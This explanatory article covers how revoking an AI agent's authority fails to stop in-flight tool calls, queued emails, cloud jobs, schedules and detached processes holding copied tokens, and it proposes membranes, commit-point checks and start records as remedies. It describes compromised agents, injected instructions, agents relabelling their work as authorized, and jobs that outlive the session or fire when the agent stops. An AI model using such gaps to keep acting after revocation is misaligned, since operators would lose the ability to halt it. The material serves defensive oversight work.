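# What revoking an AI agent's authority means for tool calls and background jobs already under way

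## What revocation cuts and what keeps running

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. People and organisations give agents authority to act for them by sending email, changing records, paying out money or starting jobs on rented computers. A *session* is one period of an agent's work under one grant of authority. *Revocation* withdraws that authority. An operator might revoke a session because the agent has gone wrong, an attacker has slipped instructions into its input, or the work is over.

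Revocation stops the agent from making new tool calls, provided that it takes effect everywhere those calls are checked. Work the agent has already started is harder to stop. By the time someone revokes its authority, there may be requests in transit, jobs on other people's machines, entries in a scheduler and access tokens copied into running programs, and none of these passes through the point where revocation takes effect. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, Zhou and Zhang (2026) count such concurrent and delayed work among the basic challenges of controlling what agents may do, and argue that checking the call that started the work is not enough on its own.

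### Tool handles and the membrane

A language model acts by writing text that names a tool and gives its arguments. The surrounding program turns that text into a request. The agent calls a tool through a reference called a *tool handle*, which may be a function in memory or a tool-list entry that points to a network address.

Much of this traffic runs over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. In its July 2026 version, which Model Context Protocol (2026) set out in a release announcement, a tool call is a single HTTP request that names the method, the tool and the arguments, and any copy of the tool server can handle it. The previous version opened a protocol session first and made every later request carry its identifier. The new one has no such session, so an operator has nothing to close at that level. A server that needs to remember something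 between calls returns an identifier, such as a basket number, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. (MCP's own documents call this identifier a handle as well. It is only a piece of text, whereas a tool handle is the means of making the call at all.)

Programmers have had a way to make such references revocable since the 1970s. *Robust Composition*, Miller's 2006 doctoral thesis, calls it Redell's caretaker, after its inventor. The operator gives the agent a small forwarding object, the caretaker, instead of the tool itself. The caretaker passes every call on to the tool as long as a switch is on, and the operator keeps a second object that can turn the switch off.

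A caretaker covers one object only. Suppose the tool is a database and the agent's call returns a live connection to it. The connection came from behind the caretaker but has no caretaker of its own, so the agent can go on using it after the operator has thrown the switch. Miller's remedy is the *membrane*, a wrapper around a session's tool handles, and around whatever they return, that an operator can switch off all at once. In Python-like form it comes to this:

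```
def make_membrane(tool):
    switch = {"on": True}

    def wrap(thing):
        if is_plain_data(thing):      # text, numbers
            return thing
        def wrapper(verb, *args):
            if not switch["on"]:
                raise Revoked()
            result = call(thing, verb, [wrap(a) for a in args])
            return wrap(result)
        return wrapper

    def revoke():
        switch["on"] = False

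    return wrap(tool), revoke
```

The code checks the switch before every new `call`. It then passes the result through `wrap`, so the database connection comes back inside a wrapper that checks the same switch. Arguments are wrapped too, so if the agent gives a tool a callback function, the tool receives a wrapped callback that revocation also disables. One `revoke()` therefore disables every live object that the session obtained through its handles, without anyone needing a list of them.

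The membrane does not wrap plain data, including passwords. Miller lets data through because it provides only "irrevocable knowledge", and revocation cannot take back what the agent has already read. This exception matters more for MCP, because Miller designed the membrane for live objects inside a programming language, while an MCP reply is entirely data. After revocation, a membrane around MCP tools still refuses every call, including one that presents an old basket number. But the basket number may still work for anyone who reaches the server by another route, unless the server checks who is presenting it.

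*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) introduces PORTICO, a coding-agent monitor that issues revocable handles, and compares it with a system that received the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. After the grants had closed, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse them, while the comparison system allowed all ten.

It does assume that the change to the switch reaches every wrapper. Large deployments often keep copies of a permission at several gateways (servers that pass tool calls on), and an update can fail to reach one of them. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) describes a test with eight gateways behind two relays, in which the link between one relay and its four gateways was cut. Both relays acknowledged and stored the revocation, but the four isolated gateways kept accepting calls, and 112 of the 225 test calls took effect.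 An acknowledgement is therefore poor evidence that the handles have stopped working. The share of calls that took effect depends on how the experimenters assigned calls to gateways, so it does not estimate how often such failures happen.

### One call, from the agent to the outside service

In the best case, there is one revocation switch and every wrapper reads it. Suppose an agent requests a $480 refund at 13:59:58 and its operator revokes the session at 14:00:00. The call takes the following path.

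1. The agent calls the refund tool through its handle. The wrapper reads the switch, finds it on and forwards the call.
2. The request travels to the tool server, which reads the amount and runs its refund code.
3. The tool server sends a request of its own to the payment service, typically with the server's credential for that service and not with anything the agent holds.
4. The payment service records the refund and replies, and the reply travels back the same way.

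Only step 1 reads the switch. When the operator changes it two seconds later, the request has already passed through the wrapper. The tool server and the payment service are handling a request that was valid when it left, and nothing in steps 2 to 4 makes either of them check whether it is still authorized. Santos-Grueiro attaches the same condition to PORTICO. Where calls run concurrently, the system must either put calls and revocations into one strict order or check the handle again immediately before the effect. Otherwise, revocation prevents new decisions, but effects the monitor has already permitted still go ahead.

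At 14:00:00 the refund is an *in-flight call*, meaning that the agent's side has sent the request but has not yet received a reply. The request may still be on the network or waiting inside the payment service, or the money may have moved and only the reply is missing. The operator cannot tell these cases apart.

If the reply arrives at 14:00:01, the code above still passes it to the agent, because the reply is plain data and the wrapper tested the switch only before sending the call. An implementer could add a second test when the reply comes back and drop it if the agent has been revoked. That would keep information from a revoked agent, which may be worth doing, but it would not stop the refund. Unless the wrapper kept a copy, dropping the reply would also discard the best evidence of whether the refund went through.

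### The commit point

An *effect* is a change outside the agent, such as a payment, a sent email or a written record. Its *commit point* is the last moment when someone can still prevent it. After that, only a new action can offset it, such as a new charge to offset a refund.

Papers differ slightly on where this line falls. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) puts it where the tool can no longer take the action back by itself, such as when the email system has accepted the message for delivery or the request that captures the payment has gone through. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls it the effect frontier and points out that an effect can cross it before the call returns, before the service reports completion and before anyone can see the result. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) puts the line where an effect needs no further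 authorization decision, which can be earlier. If a mail system checks authority only when it accepts a batch, Zhu and Wang's line falls at acceptance, even though an administrator could delete the unsent messages for some time afterwards. The later line is the useful one for someone carrying out a revocation, because a stop can still work between the two.

Closing the connection to the tool server can stop an in-flight call, but only before the commit point. An engineering article, *The Downstream API That Kept Writing After the User Cancelled the Conversation*, distinguishes three outcomes. The server may detect the closed connection before it commits the write, and abort. It may detect it afterwards, when it can only log that the client has gone. Or it may never detect it, because it has queued the request for a worker to run later. The caller cannot tell which of these has happened, and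 under the current rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) it also loses the reply. According to the MCP changelog, a broken response stream loses the request in flight, and the client has to send it again as a new one. Resending a refund would risk paying it twice, but if the session has been revoked, the wrapper refuses the new request.

Withdrawing permission at the service itself is also not enough if the service checks permission before the commit point. Santos-Grueiro tested this on Kafka, a widely used system for storing and passing on streams of messages. He paused a write request just after it had passed its permission check, deleted the access rule, and waited until every server in the group had applied the deletion. When he let the request continue, it wrote its record. Every server was enforcing the new rule correctly, but the request had already passed the check. Santos-Grueiro's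 remedy was a gate that blocks new use of the revoked permission, lets earlier requests such as the paused write finish, and only then reports that the revocation is complete.

Commonly used agent software has the same kind of gap. Khan tested whether a pause for approval, a cancellation or a timeout prevents the effects it is meant to block in six open-source agent frameworks. The controls did not fully work in any of them.

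### Six things under way at 14:00:00

*Paradigm Regained*, an earlier paper by Miller and Shapiro, distinguishes a program's *permission*, what it may do to the things it can reach directly, from its *authority*, the effects it can cause directly or through other programs. If Alice sends Bob copies of a file, he has authority to read it even if he has no permission to. Similarly, the membrane closes an agent's direct route to the tools, but any work the agent has already passed on to servers, queues and processes has its own routes.

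Zhu and Wang call anything that can preserve, transmit or exercise authority a *carrier*, including tasks, child processes, credentials, timers, queue records and reservations. The invented session below has six things under way when its operator revokes it at 14:00:00.

| Item | What the agent started | Kind of carrier | State at 14:00:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A $480 refund, requested at 13:59:58 | Sent request | No answer yet |
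| B | An export of the customer table | Remote task | Running, due to finish at 14:10 |
| C | A batch job at a cloud provider | Cloud job | Running, with its own credential valid until 14:45 |
| D | A nightly job with a stored API key | Schedule | Idle until 02:00 |
| E | An email to 200 people | Queued messages | 120 delivered, 80 queued |
| F | A detached process on the local machine | Process with its own credential | Running, with a copied token valid until 14:30 |

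The refund (A) has already passed the wrapper, as traced above.

The export (B) also began as a tool call, but that call has already returned. The Agentic AI Foundation mentions video conversion, database migration and the preparation of long reports as work that takes too long for an ordinary request and reply. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the specification of an MCP extension for such work, lets a server answer a tool call with a task identifier instead of a result. The agent's side only declares that it can handle such an answer, and the server decides whether a given call becomes a task. The server must store the task durably before it returns the identifier. The export is therefore a *background job*, work that continues after the call that started it has returned, but it looks finished from the wrapper's side because the call returned a string. The same revision of the protocol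 removed the request for listing tasks, because without protocol sessions a server cannot safely limit the list to one client's tasks. An operator who lacks the identifier therefore cannot use MCP to find out what is still running.

With the cloud job (C), the authority has also passed to a different credential. The provider started the job under a credential of its own, and it checks that credential, not the agent's session, when the job reads a file or writes to a database. More generally, Zhu and Wang write that a token may already have been used to create another token or authenticate a durable job before anyone revokes it, and that revoking the original then removes only one of several carriers of authority.

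No process from the schedule (D) is running at 14:00:00, so a search for live processes would find nothing, and the session could look finished for twelve hours. At 02:00 the scheduler will start the job with the key it has on file, and it will do so every night until someone removes the entry or disables the key. The clock is at least a predictable trigger. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so stopping the agent starts the task.

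The email (E) was one tool call with 200 commit points, one for each recipient, and 120 of them have passed. The other 80 messages sit in a queue, and the worker that empties it processes them without checking with the session that put them there. Zhu and Wang build their main counterexample on a queue like this one. A controller receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the token and sees the local process exit. All three observations are correct, but the queue had already accepted a message, and a remote worker can still act on it.

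The detached process (F) shows the consequence of the exception for plain data. Its token is a string of characters, and any program that presents the string gets access. Miller treats such data as limited by knowledge rather than permission, since anyone who can work out or obtain a number has it, whether it is 7 or a private key. The agent copied the token into F, which no longer depends on the agent's own process and calls the outside service directly, without going through a wrapper. F can keep using the token until 14:30, even if the operator kills the agent's program.

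When the switch goes off at 14:00:00, the wrapper will refuse new work, but all six pieces of work in the table will carry on as they would have done anyway. The membrane will also block the agent's side from checking on the export or asking the tool server to cancel it, because both requests go through the same handles. An operator who wants to ask the server to stop the export needs a separate route to it, with credentials that the revocation did not affect, and must have recorded the task identifier beforehand.

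## Deciding what revocation must guarantee

When an operator revokes the session at 14:00:00, six pieces of work are under way, and the operator may not want the same outcome for all of them. Stopping the mailing halfway makes sense if the agent picked the wrong recipients, but not if the session has just ended normally. Developers have to settle these cases in advance because different outcomes need different mechanisms. A switch on the tool handles prevents new calls, but holding back the 80 queued messages requires a check in the mail service.

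### Five possible guarantees

The possible guarantees run from weak to strong, and the email (E) shows what each would mean in practice.

1. No new use. The agent can start nothing more. All 80 queued messages still go out.
2. Let running work finish. The agent can start nothing more, and the operator waits for existing work to end before calling the revocation complete. The 80 messages go out, and the operator knows when the last one has gone.
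3. Ask running work to stop. The operator sends the mail service a cancellation request. The service may drop all 80 messages, some of them or none.
4. No further effects. Nothing commits under the grant once the block is in place. If that happens at 14:00:00, none of the 80 messages goes out, even if the mail worker tries to send them.
5. Offset past effects. The operator blocks the 80 messages and also sends a correction to the 120 people who already have the email.

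The order reflects how much of the session's work the operator tries to prevent or reverse, but it indicates little about how certain the result is. Waiting for work to finish ends in a known state, whereas a request to stop may produce only an acknowledgement.

In Zhu and Wang's queue example, the cancellation had been acknowledged, the token had been revoked and the process had exited, but a queued message could still lead to an effect. Acknowledgements are therefore not enough for an operator who needs to prevent all further effects.

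### Closure and quiescence

"No further effects" needs a more exact definition, since an operator may be happy for some effects to happen. Santos-Grueiro supplies one by following authority along a path:

```
g  →  a  →  c  →  F  →  e

g   the grant
a   one authorization issued under the grant
c   a carrier of that authorization
F   the commit point
e   the effect
```

For the refund (A), *g* is the session's grant and *a* is the permission the wrapper gave at 13:59:58. The carrier *c* is the request on its way to the payment service, and *e* is the $480 refund.

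Some effects are acceptable and others are not. Let *H* be the history of effects so far, and let φ be the application's policy, which accepts or rejects whole histories. Then:

```
acceptable(a, H, e)  =  permitted(a, e)  and  φ(H followed by e) = 1
```

The authorization must cover the effect, and the policy must allow that effect given the history so far. For example, a policy may allow a refund the first time but not the second.

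Santos-Grueiro defines four conditions on this basis:

- *Future-use closure* holds for a grant when no later attempt under it can obtain a new authorization.
- *Instance-effect closure* holds for one issued authorization when none of its carriers can still reach an unacceptable effect.
- *Lineage closure* holds for a grant when it has future-use closure and every authorization it ever issued has instance-effect closure.
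- *Quiescence* holds for one issued authorization when none of its carriers can reach any effect, acceptable or not.

Effect closure and quiescence cover only what can happen before the controlling software can next intervene. Work that must pass another check before it proceeds does not violate either one.

A system can have future-use closure without effect closure. At 14:00:00 every wrapper refuses new calls, but if the operator's policy now rejects the refund already in flight, the authorization behind that refund is still open. The authorization behind Santos-Grueiro's paused Kafka write was also open.

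The reverse implication also fails, since existing work can finish while new use is still allowed. Suppose every call the session had made was complete at 13:50. No existing authorization could have caused anything more, but the agent could have made a new call a second later. The operator can rely on an empty task list only after blocking new use.

Quiescence implies effect closure, because a carrier that can reach no effect can reach no unacceptable one. Effect closure does not imply quiescence, as Santos-Grueiro shows with a code merge on GitHub, a service for reviewing and combining software changes. A reviewer approves a proposed change at version *h*₁, and an agent sends GitHub a request to merge it. GitHub's interface lets the agent include the version identifier in the request, so that GitHub merges the change only if it is still at *h*₁. While the request is running, the authorization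 is not quiescent, because a merge could happen at any moment, but it is effect-closed, because the only merge it can produce is the approved one.

When Santos-Grueiro attached the identifier in 25 paired tests, GitHub merged every unchanged proposal and refused every changed one. Without the identifier, GitHub merged all 25 changed proposals. The version of GitHub's MCP server that he tested gives the agent no way to attach the identifier. In a run through that server, someone changed the proposal from *h*₁ to *h*₂ after the server had read it, and GitHub merged *h*₂.

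Merging *h*₁ is acceptable only while the operator still wants it. Under a policy that rejects every later use of a revoked grant, merging *h*₁ is as unacceptable as merging *h*₂, so effect closure requires that the request produce no effect. Choosing between "let running work finish" and "no further effects" therefore means choosing φ. The first policy accepts the effects of work that the wrapper authorized before 14:00:00, and the second rejects them.

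Offsetting an effect afterwards is not a substitute for preventing it. Santos-Grueiro applies the policy after every effect, so a violation still counts even if someone later reverses the effect. A new $480 charge may correct the accounts, but the revocation still failed to prevent the refund.

Zhu and Wang use the word quiescence for a wider condition than Santos-Grueiro, whose version covers one authorization. Theirs covers a whole grant, including all of its carriers across every service within the declared boundary. They identify the grant by its original source and its *epoch*, a counter that goes up at revocation. The grant is quiescent when no service can accept a new effect that depends on it, and when records account for the relevant effects that services accepted before their own blocks were in place.

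Zhu and Wang's condition also does not apply to other grants, so a revoked session can be quiescent while the server runs another session's jobs. The revoked session is not quiescent if the nightly job (D) will still act at 02:00, even if every machine is idle until then. The condition does not require that the agent's task succeeded or that anyone reversed its earlier effects. From here on, *quiescence* means, as it does for Zhu and Wang, that a revoked grant has no remaining path to a new effect.

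### How far the work has got

*AI Agent Internet Architecture* (Park and Siddique, 2026) is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It proposes requiring agent protocols to define separately how revocation affects proposed, accepted, executing and completed tasks. A protocol would also have to specify whether revocation stops only new tasks, cancels accepted ones as well, or affects who can collect results later. For the export (B), an operator could let the job finish to avoid a half-written file, but still refuse to give the file to the agent.

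A proposed task is the easiest to deal with, since the operator can usually discard it. A service that has accepted a task may hold a durable record of it, as the mail queue does for the 80 messages, and someone then has to remove that record or block its effect. An executing task may have its own credentials, like the cloud job (C), or may have passed work to other programs. Near the commit point, the task may take effect before an attempt to stop it succeeds.

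When a request's outcome is unknown, as with the refund, revocation should guarantee that the effect is prevented if it has not committed and offset if it has. Zhou and Zhang write that someone must find out which case applies by querying the service or obtaining a record that confirms the outcome.

Committed effects also differ in how well anyone can offset them. The company can charge a customer again after a mistaken refund, but as Zhou and Zhang point out, no compensating action can undo a disclosure. If the customer table reaches an outsider at 14:10, the operator can do little more than ask for its deletion. An operator therefore has reason to insist on preventing the export, even if it would accept compensation for a payment of similar importance.

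AEGIS's *AIAM-1*, a specification for governing agents, forbids using revoked authority for any action that has not committed at the moment of revocation. The gateway must deny submitted actions that it has not yet executed and re-evaluate queued ones against the new state. Executed actions stand and are recorded. The rule is a sensible default after an attack, but a gateway cannot by itself enforce it on a request that has already left, such as the refund. Applied without exceptions, the rule would also interrupt a database migration just as it would a fraudulent payment.

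### Why the operator is revoking

When a session ends routinely, it is usually right to let running work finish, because somebody wanted it. The nightly job is an exception because it starts again every night and has no final run. If the company wants it to continue, someone should issue a new grant for it. Otherwise, the operator should remove it.

After a mistake, the operator has to work out which work the mistake affects. If the agent chose the wrong mailing list, the 80 messages should stop, but the export may still be good.

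A compromised agent is a different case because the operator no longer knows which effects anyone wanted. Zhu and Wang assume an adversary who controls the agent's planning and may try to relabel its work as independently authorized. Under that assumption, the operator can't rely on the agent's account of which jobs are harmless. The safe choice is to prevent all further effects, including those made with any credential the agent copied.

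The hardest choices involve work that does damage when it stops halfway. Suppose an agent is moving customer records from an old database table to a new one, and half of them have moved. Letting the migration finish would leave the database consistent, but stopping it now would leave the records split between two tables, and an application that expects them all in one place may fail. Santos-Grueiro's formal model accounts for this concern by requiring a control scheme to complete the application's required work as well as prevent unacceptable effects, since otherwise a scheme that refused everything would count as a success.

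Waiting for the migration to finish also has risks. In the meantime, it keeps changing data under authority that someone has decided to withdraw. It may start further jobs, and if it hangs, the operator could wait indefinitely. After a compromise, the migration might itself be the attack, in which case letting it finish could do harm even if it leaves the database consistent.

A deadline removes part of the difficulty. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes a reference architecture in which each delegation record specifies the longest acceptable delay before a revocation reaches work running elsewhere. It also calls for failure records that show whether a retry is safe and whether someone must compensate for a partial effect. A builder could treat a migration similarly by limiting how long it may continue and dividing it into batches that each leave the database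 consistent. The operator could then let the current batch finish and stop the migration. After a compromise, the operator could inspect the remaining batches and run them under a new grant.

### Work that a second grant also authorizes

Some work already has another grant behind it. Agents often delegate to other agents, and one agent may receive authority from several. Suppose a company authorizes a scheduling agent and a billing agent. Both delegate to a records agent, which in turn delegates to a mail agent:

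```
company → scheduling → records → mail
company → billing    → records
```

Now the company withdraws the scheduling agent's delegation to the records agent. One common method revokes all authority below the withdrawn link, which stops both the records agent and the mail agent. But the billing agent still authorizes the records agent, and through it the mail agent, so both should have kept working.

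Revoking authority only within one organisation can cause the opposite error, leaving an agent running when it should stop. Suppose, in the same example, that billing never delegated to the records agent and that a second company runs the mail agent. Withdrawing the same delegation should then stop both the records and mail agents, because neither has any other source of authority. A revocation that reaches only the first company's systems stops the records agent but leaves the mail agent running. Existing tools often have this limit. For example, in OAuth, a widely used standard for access tokens, revocation happens at the server that issued the token.

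Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, describe a revocation system that instead computes which agents have lost every authorizing path. Let *G* be the graph of delegations and *R* the set of withdrawn ones. Let reach(*G*) be all the agents that someone can get to by starting from an original source of authority and following delegations. The agents that should lose authority are:

```
T(R, G)  =  reach(G)  minus  reach(G without R)
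```

An agent belongs to this set exactly when every path to it includes at least one withdrawn delegation. In the original example, all four agents are reachable at the start. The results for several withdrawals are easy to work out by hand.

| Withdrawn delegation | Agents still reachable | Agents that lose authority | Agents that a tree cut removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling → records | Scheduling, billing, records, mail | None | Records, mail |
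| Company → scheduling | Billing, records, mail | Scheduling | Scheduling, records, mail |
| Records → mail | Scheduling, billing, records | Mail | Mail |
| Scheduling → records and billing → records, together | Scheduling, billing | Records, mail | Records, mail |

In the double withdrawal, neither withdrawal alone removes any agent, because the other delegation keeps the records agent authorized. A program that computed each result separately against the original graph and then combined them would therefore remove no agents, even though the records agent has lost both its sources of authority. On randomly generated graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sampled sets of withdrawals. VERA avoids this error by removing the whole set *R* before it computes what is still reachable.

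Liu and colleagues tested VERA on agent software by running 25 combinations of workflow and input, 20 times each, in LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one source of authority. The researchers then replayed 320 withdrawals in which the affected agent had another authorizing parent. In all 320 cases, VERA kept the agent and the tree cut removed it.

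Over a larger set of 1,960 withdrawals, the tree cut identified exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases. A cut within one organisation did so in 49.0%, but it missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed an organisational boundary. VERA was right every time, but the researchers defined the right answer by the same formula, so the simpler methods' failures are more informative. These were controlled workflows, so the percentages do not estimate how often such failures happen in practice. Some evidence suggests that nodes with several parents are common, since 31 of the 47 graphs that the researchers extracted from 28 public LangGraph applications had one. However, those graphs show how control passes through the programs, not who granted authority to whom.

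VERA also assumes that an agent should keep its authority as long as one delegation path survives. If the records agent needs approval from both scheduling and billing, withdrawing either delegation should stop it, but the formula would leave it authorized. The formula also covers only withdrawn delegations. If an attacker has stolen the records agent's key, the operator should revoke that agent outright, however many delegations it still has.

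Even when VERA identifies the right agents, the operator still has to decide what happens to their jobs. The records agent may keep its authority through billing but still have a queued job that scheduling gave it before the withdrawal. Zhu and Wang discuss such a shared worker. Shutting down the worker would stop valid work, but leaving the job alone would let it run under the revoked grant, because the worker remains authorized for other reasons.

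Their solution is to record which grants each job relies on, including when it needs several together. When the operator revokes one of those grants, the job may continue only if other current grants are sufficient. The system must make a fresh authorization decision and switch the job to those grants in one indivisible step, without changing what the job does. Other jobs it has started do not switch automatically. For the records agent, this means that billing's delegation must cover the particular job that scheduling requested, not just something else the same agent does.

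In the invented session, no other grant covers any of the six items. The table below gives a guarantee for each item at a routine end of session and after a compromise. After a mistake, the operator would choose one of the two guarantees for each item. The detached process (F) gets the same treatment in both cases, because nobody has agreed to let it continue. At a routine end, the cloud job (C) may finish, but the operator should not renew its credential.

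| Item | Phase at 14:00:00 | Guarantee at a routine end | Guarantee after a compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $480 refund | Executing or committed, and the operator cannot tell which | Let it finish | No further effects if it has not committed; otherwise offset it with a new charge |
| B: Customer export | Executing | Let it finish, due at 14:10 | No further effects |
| C: Cloud job | Executing, with its own credential | Let it finish, by 14:45 at the latest | No further effects |
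| D: Nightly job | Accepted, with the next run at 02:00 | No further effects, unless someone issues a new grant | No further effects |
| E: Email to 200 people | 120 messages committed, 80 accepted | Let the 80 go out | No further effects from the 80; offset the 120 with a correction |
| F: Detached process | Executing, with a copied token | No further effects | No further effects |

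## Recording what the agent starts

The operator has to know that each of the six items exists before giving it its guarantee. The membrane cannot list them because it only forwards calls and reads a switch, so the list has to come from *start records*. A start record is a durable entry, written before work is dispatched, that identifies the session that started the work and how to stop it.

Without complete records, an operator can leave unknown work running or stop everything that might belong to the session. Lu notes that a shutdown based on incomplete records may interrupt unrelated tasks. A missing record also weakens any claim about the grant as a whole. Santos-Grueiro's lineage closure requires every authorization issued under a grant to be closed, and an operator can't check an authorization without knowing it exists.

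### Writing the record before the call

Writing the record only after the job has started risks leaving the job unrecorded, because the service's reply, which contains the job's identifier, may never arrive. Suppose the request for the cloud job (C) reaches the provider and the connection then drops. The job runs with a credential valid until 14:45, and nobody on the agent's side has the job's identifier.

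Skeet's *Idempotency for BigQuery load jobs using Google.Cloud.BigQuery.V2* discusses this case for BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Without an identifier, the caller can only list all the jobs in the project and look for one that resembles the job it meant to create. Retrying without looking can be worse. CDAP's *Fix data inconsistency issue in case of retries in BigQuery replication plugin* describes a network error that could occur just after a request to create a job had reached BigQuery. The plugin waited 90 seconds and tried again, which ran a second job and duplicated the data. An operator revoking an agent's authority after such a retry might stop the second job, whose identifier arrived, and never learn about the first.

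The remedy is for the caller to choose an identifier of its own, an *operation key*, and save it before sending anything:

```
def start(tool, args, details):
    key = new_random_key()
    records.save(key, session, epoch, details, state="intended")
    reply = tool.call(args, operation_key=key)
    records.update(key, remote_id=reply.id, state="started")
```

If the program crashes after `save` but before `call`, the record describes work that never started, and the operator wastes time searching for it. If it crashes after `call`, the job may be running, but the record contains the key that the service received with the request. If the program called first and saved afterwards, a crash between the two steps would leave a running job with no record. For the same reason, the wrapper must refuse to send the call when it cannot save the record, so the agent stops working whenever the record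 store is down.

The scheme depends on the service accepting a key, as many services do. For rented machines on Amazon's cloud, the key is a token of up to 64 characters that the caller includes in the request, according to AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests*. If the caller repeats a successful request with the same token and parameters, the repeat succeeds without doing anything further. If the token is the same but the parameters differ, the request fails with an error. AWS also accepts such a token when a caller starts a container task. Google Cloud's *Running jobs programmatically* explains that a caller can choose the identifier for a BigQuery job.

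A key prevents duplicates only within a limited area. On EC2, that area is one region or one availability zone (a separate group of data centres within a region), depending on the request. A retry sent to a different zone can start a second machine under the same key. The record needs to include the location, and an operator searching for the key has to check everywhere a retry could have gone.

The key also has to survive a restart. BigQuery's client libraries generate a job identifier automatically, which helps after a dropped connection but not after a crash if the identifier was only in memory. AWS warns that its durable-execution software, which resumes interrupted workflows, by default reruns an interrupted step from the beginning. If the step generates its own key, each rerun looks like a new operation, so the program should create and save the key before the step begins.

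A program can avoid storing the key by computing it from the job's contents. Astronomer documents a component of Airflow, a widely used job scheduler, that derives the BigQuery job identifier from the job's configuration. After a crash, the component computes the same identifier, finds the existing job and can reattach to it. But two deliberate runs with identical settings also get the same identifier, so the component can be set to use a random one instead. A random key saved in advance is better for start records, because each record should correspond to one decision to start something.

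### What the record contains

A useful start record has eight fields that the wrapper can fill in before the call:

- The session and its epoch connect the work to the grant. The epoch lets a service distinguish work from before the revocation from work under a later grant.
- The parent is whatever started this piece of work, which may be another job. By following parents, the operator can find everything that descends from one call.
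- The operation key identifies the work before the service has given it an identifier.
- The location includes the service, account and region, or the machine and process group.
- The credential field names the credential that the work uses. It should contain a reference such as a key number, never the secret itself.
- The last two fields describe how to cancel the work and how to compensate for it, meaning how to offset effects that have already committed.

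After the service replies, the wrapper adds the service's own identifier and the state of the work. The entries for the export, the cloud job and the nightly job all belong to the same session and have its current epoch, *n*. Revocation raises the session's epoch to *n* + 1.

| Field | B: customer export | C: cloud job | D: nightly job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session and epoch | The example session, *n* | The example session, *n* | The example session, *n* |
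| Parent | The agent's export call | The agent's call to start the job | The agent's call to create the schedule |
| Operation key | `op-B` | `op-C` | `op-D` |
| Where it runs | Tool server, as an MCP task | Cloud provider's account and region | Scheduler, next run at 02:00 |
| Credential used | The tool server's own database credential | The job's credential, valid until 14:45 | A stored API key |
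| How to cancel | MCP's cancel method, with the task identifier | The provider's stop request, with the job identifier | Remove the schedule and disable the key |
| How to compensate | Delete the file; nothing offsets a disclosure | Restore the data it changed from a backup | Restore the data that each completed run changed |
| Added after the reply | Task identifier | Job identifier | Schedule identifier |

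The nightly job's entry covers only the schedule, so each run should get its own entry with the schedule as its parent. Otherwise, an operator who revokes the session at 02:05 could remove the schedule and overlook the run that started at 02:00.

Someone should also test the cancellation field before relying on it. In BigQuery, whoever creates a job automatically receives permission to view and update it. If the agent's account created the job and the operator then disables that account, the operator can't use that permission. Google Cloud's *Manage jobs* lists the permission the operator needs instead, which covers cancelling any job in the project. If a job can't be cancelled, the wrapper can find that out before the call, and could ask a person for approval or refuse to start the work.

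If jobs may continue under a second grant, as the records agent's jobs might, the record also needs Zhu and Wang's list of the grants each job can rely on, with a note of which ones the system selected. For a session with one grant, the session field alone is enough.

The agent should not write these records itself. A compromised agent could leave entries out, and even a well-behaved one may be unable to list everything its commands have started. Lu requires the environment to keep the records and prevent agents from modifying them. The wrapper is a natural place to create them because every ordinary tool call passes through it.

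### Task identifiers in MCP

An operation key may not help with the export, because under MCP the server generates the task identifier. If the server's reply is lost, the task exists and may be running, but the client never received the identifier.

Model Context Protocol (2025) offered a partial remedy, an optional method called `tasks/list` that let a client ask a server for its tasks. The July 2026 version removed the method. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal that redesigned tasks, this was because a server should return only the caller's own tasks, or one client could read or cancel another's. The server therefore has to link each task to a caller. The old version left this to each server's own permission system, and in many cases a server cannot do it.

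Such a server can protect its tasks only by making their identifiers impossible to guess. It can look up an identifier that a client presents, but it cannot tell that two identifiers belong to the same client unless it stores more information. The protocol session could have linked them, but the same version removed sessions.

The old method would often have been a poor guide for revocation anyway, because many protocol sessions did not correspond to one period of work under one grant. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, the proposal that removed protocol sessions, reports that client programs used them differently. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, most desktop programs opened one at launch and kept it until they closed, and web clients typically opened one per page. If a server had limited its list to a protocol session, an operator would have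 seen at most one call's work from ChatGPT, but work from several unrelated conversations from most desktop programs.

The client therefore has to keep the identifiers itself. The Tasks proposal recommends, but does not require, that clients save them to durable storage so that they can keep checking on a task after a crash. Alexander warns that software that summarises a long conversation may discard an identifier and orphan the state it refers to, so the agent's conversation is not a safe place to keep them. The wrapper should copy the task identifier into the start record as the reply passes through, so that it remains available even if it drops out of the model's context.

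The server decides which calls become tasks, so the wrapper must write a start record before every call that might start background work. A client that cannot keep records may instead omit the declaration that it supports tasks, in which case the server must return an ordinary result or reject the call with an error. This prevents MCP tasks but not other background work, because a tool can still start a job elsewhere and report it in an ordinary text result.

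Several of the protocol's rules suit a client waiting for a result better than an operator carrying out a revocation:

- A client may delete everything it has stored about a task as soon as it sends a cancellation. The operator should keep the start record, because the task may still finish.
- A server may delete expired tasks. A reply that the task cannot be found does not show that the export never ran.
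- A server may treat the task identifier as proof of access. The record store then contains secrets, and its builder has to protect it accordingly.
- A server must check on each request that the caller has permission to access the task. If it has tied the export to the agent's identity, it may refuse the operator's separate credential unless someone has arranged access beforehand.

None of this recovers an identifier that was lost with the reply. A tool's developer can help by accepting the operation key as an ordinary argument and storing it with the job. The developer could also provide a tool that lists the caller's jobs. Alexander suggests such tools for models that have lost track of what they created, but does not require them.

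### Work that other work starts

Start records cover work that begins with a tool call, but they can miss further work started by that work. For example, the detached process (F) might have begun when the agent ran a shell command. The wrapper forwarded one command and received one reply, so it could not detect that the command had left a process running. Work that continues after whatever started it has ended or been cancelled is called an *orphan*.

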